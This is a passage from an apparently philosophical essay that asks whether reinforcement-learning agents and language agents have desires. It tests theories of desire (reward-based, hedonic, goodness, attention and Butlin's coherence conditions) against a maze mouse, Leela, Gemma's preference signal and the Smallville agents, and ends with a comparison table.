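On Pober's revised theory, wanting juice means expecting, through the reward system, that juice will be rewarding. The desire is the system's standing readiness to learn from cues that predict juice. He also appeals to two everyday cases. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but when he bites into it he finds it too sweet. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs but loves them when she tries them. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer didn't want the chocolate. Its defenders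 can reply that Marge wanted a broader kind of taste and didn't know that frogs' legs had it, but Pober finds it more natural to say that she acquired a new desire.

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expectations but rejected the idea because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober answers that a desire can have the same content as a prediction, because the desire's direction of fit depends on what the agent should do with that content.

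During the mouse's training, the critic predicts reward and learns from the error, so it is the obvious candidate for a desire on the revised theory. But Pober's argument about timing doesn't fit it well. In his account of the brain, expected reward both motivates the animal and helps it learn, while a PPO agent's critic only helps the agent learn. Agents such as AlphaGo, which use learned values to choose actions, are closer to Pober's picture, although those values no longer drive learning once training ends.

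### Pleasure, goodness and attention

The experiments are less relevant to theories that make feeling or judgement central to desire. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when you imagine it. There is no sign that the mouse imagines anything. The Sokoban network at least computes routes it hasn't taken, but no experiment has shown that it takes pleasure in them.

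Butlin suggests conditions for experience that feels good or bad, such as motivating approach and feeding into further thinking, and these could guide a search for pleasure. Turning left at a junction because of past conditioning wouldn't meet them. Channel 55 partly meets them, because it helps the mouse approach the cheese by feeding later layers. The state must also be conscious, which patching can't test.

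Galen Strawson, who also defends a pleasure-based theory, thinks there could be creatures that have desires but no dispositions to act. If he is right, we can't use the deletion test to find where an agent's desires are, because the test is based only on actions.

Other philosophers hold that to want something is to believe it is good, or for it to appear good. Rats are a difficulty for this view, because they seem to want to get away from cats but probably have no concept of goodness. The mouse in the maze probably has no such concept either. Gemma's preference signal is a better candidate for representing a task as good, though it may represent something broader.

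In T. M. Scanlon's sense of desire, the thought of what someone wants keeps returning in a favourable light and directs their attention to reasons for it. The mouse processes each picture afresh, so no thought can keep returning. Leela has attention heads, but they move information between squares, which is not the same as dwelling on reasons.

### Radioman and the frozen mouse

Warren Quinn's Radioman, introduced in 1993, is simply disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. Most people who hear the story think he doesn't really want the radios on, although a simple action-based theory of desire implies that he does.

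The frozen mouse looks a lot like Radioman. The reward theory excludes both, since a disposition to turn on radios or fetch cheese doesn't make either outcome a reward. Pober concedes that it is fair to worry about an otherwise unchanged Radioman whose reward system does respond when he turns on a radio.

Butlin uses Radioman to argue for richer conditions for desire in *The agency in language agents*, a response to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise the exchange. A language agent is a language model inside a program that repeatedly calls it and supplies it with memories and usually a list of goals. Butlin grants that these systems represent their goals, which brings them closer to having desires than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. But Radioman also has a state that combines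 with his beliefs to produce action, and his case is strange because that state has no connection with anything else he cares about.

Butlin therefore adds two conditions. One is that the agent uses its desires in practical reasoning, so we can judge how it chooses actions by how well those actions serve its objectives. Language models learn to predict text, and it is an open question whether they have also acquired the function of serving the goals in their prompts.

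The other condition is that the agent acquires and changes its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. In humans, shared reward signals underlie different desires, frustration pushes people to revise desires that clash, and new activities change what people want. People can also reflect on a desire and endorse or repress it.

The best-known language agents fail the coherence condition. Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls 25 characters. One character, whose written goals included planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked them for suggestions. But the designers wrote the characters' goals, and the characters reflect on their memories without revising those goals.

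The mouse does better in some respects. Both its attractions came from the same reward, and training selected its moves because they led to that reward. Brown and Young's maze agents, which also learned from reward, ranked unfamiliar objects fairly consistently. But nothing revises the mouse's attractions now, so it could walk to an empty corner a thousand times without becoming any less likely to go there again.

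This disqualifies the mouse if an agent must still be able to revise its desires, but not if a coherent history is enough. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, which slightly favours the stricter reading. But Butlin's conditions may describe typical human desires rather than requirements for having any desire. A person who lost the ability to revise their desires would presumably still have the desires they had before.

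Butlin's earlier *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) gives an account of desire that, unlike Schroeder's, sharply separates desires from basic drives. A newer chapter, *Desire in AI*, considers arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, and proposes that such cases can help to evaluate sets of conditions for desire. The frozen mouse is useful in this way because it separates acting from learning, which normally go together in animals.

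### Desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nearly all the leading theories of belief and desire imply that language agents have both. The party planner in Smallville is disposed to make the party happen, and its conversations would be hard to interpret without mentioning the party. On Jerry Fodor's view, beliefs and desires are representations that have content and the right kind of causal powers. The planner's memory contains an English sentence describing what it wants, and that sentence affects what it does.

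The main exceptions, they say, are theories that require conscious pleasure and some that model desire closely on human psychology. They think many dispositional and interpretationist theories extend to much simpler systems, which would probably include the mouse. But they don't assess the reward theory in their survey of theories of belief and desire. On that theory, a language agent with fixed weights and goals could lack desires for the same reason as the mouse.

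To exclude puppets, they add a Reality Requirement, under which a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. The mouse normally passes, because no engineer has beliefs or desires about each of its moves. It might fail if researchers dictated every step by editing channel 55.

They also discuss Radioman. Following the philosopher Chris Heathwood, they distinguish a mere disposition to act from genuine attraction, and suggest that an agent may be genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals rather than by rote habit. Leela's knight sacrifice, which depends on information about where it leads, more plausibly passes this test than the mouse's walk to the corner. According to the course slides, the two sides use similar distinctions to reach opposite conclusions about language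 agents. Butlin also requires the right kind of history, which the Smallville characters lack.

This distinction matters to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini because they want to know whether AI systems have wellbeing. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that if genuine desires require experience, a system without consciousness might have desires and still have no welfare. Mogensen's *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (2024) argues that if fulfilling a desire is good for whoever has it, some individuals with no capacity for consciousness should count as welfare subjects.

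Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument also creates a problem for the policy-only claim. The party planner's desire, if it has one, is a sentence in a text file, which the program includes in the input to the policy, a language model. If an engineer deletes the sentence, the planner will probably stop planning the party, although the policy hasn't changed. So the desire may lie outside the policy for a reason unrelated to a critic. One could reply that the sentence is only an instruction and the desire is whatever state it produces in the model. Supporting that reply would require experiments on the model's activations, like those on Gemma's preference signal.

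### The theories and the policy-only argument

Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to artificial agents. Attributing desires is difficult partly because evidence of desire under one theory can be irrelevant under another. Holistic theories are meant to avoid this choice by considering the effects of desire together. In the functionalist version, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual roles, including those in action, pleasure, judgement and attention. A state in the mouse plays one of these roles to a fair degree, but there is little sign of the others, and nobody has said exactly how many are enough.

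The policy-only argument has three premises: (1) desire-like states are those that guide action at run time, whatever happened during learning; (2) only the policy runs in a deployed agent; and (3) policies contain representations of goals or value that guide action. No theory of desire bears on premise 2, because whether it is true depends on the agent's program.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 1. If a state has to guide action to be a desire, a critic that plays no part in choosing actions can't contain one. If guiding action is also enough, the goal signals in the policy count as desires. If it is necessary but not enough, as on Butlin's conditions, the critic is still excluded, and the policy's goal signals have to meet further conditions. On the reward theory and some pleasure-based theories, a desire doesn't have to guide action, so the critic could contain one.

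| Theory | Findings that would count | What they could not show | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | The mouse finds cheese in new mazes | Which dispositions are only quirks | Nothing, but it doesn't need premise 3 |
| Disposition to act on beliefs | The mouse goes where an edit falsely places the cheese | Whether belief and desire are separate in the network | Nothing, but it doesn't need premise 3 |
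| Function of producing action | Training strengthened moves that led to cheese | Whether the mouse succeeds or malfunctions when it goes to the corner | Premise 1, where it sets learning aside |
| Interpretationism | Treating the policy as an agent predicts its behaviour best | Which internal state is the desire | Premise 1, if it makes desires internal states |
| Reward theory | Edits during training change what the agent learns | Anything about desire from steering a policy that can't learn | Premise 1: desires needn't guide action, and guiding it isn't enough |
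| Pober's revised theory | Reward predictions respond to cues and drive learning | Whether a critic that doesn't motivate action fits the theory | Premise 1: guiding action isn't enough |
| Pleasure | None so far | Whether any state feels good | Premise 1: desires needn't guide action, and guiding it isn't enough |
| Goodness | Gemma's preference signal changes its choices | Whether the signal makes a task appear good | Premise 1: guiding action isn't enough |
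| Attention | A system's goals keep directing its attention to reasons | Whether an attention head attends in Scanlon's sense | Premise 1: guiding action isn't enough |
| Butlin's conditions | Lookahead, plans and consistent rankings | Whether a coherent history is enough once learning stops | Premise 1: guiding action isn't enough, and learning matters |
| Holistic functionalism | Any of the above, as partial evidence | How many roles are enough | Premise 1: guiding action is only one role |
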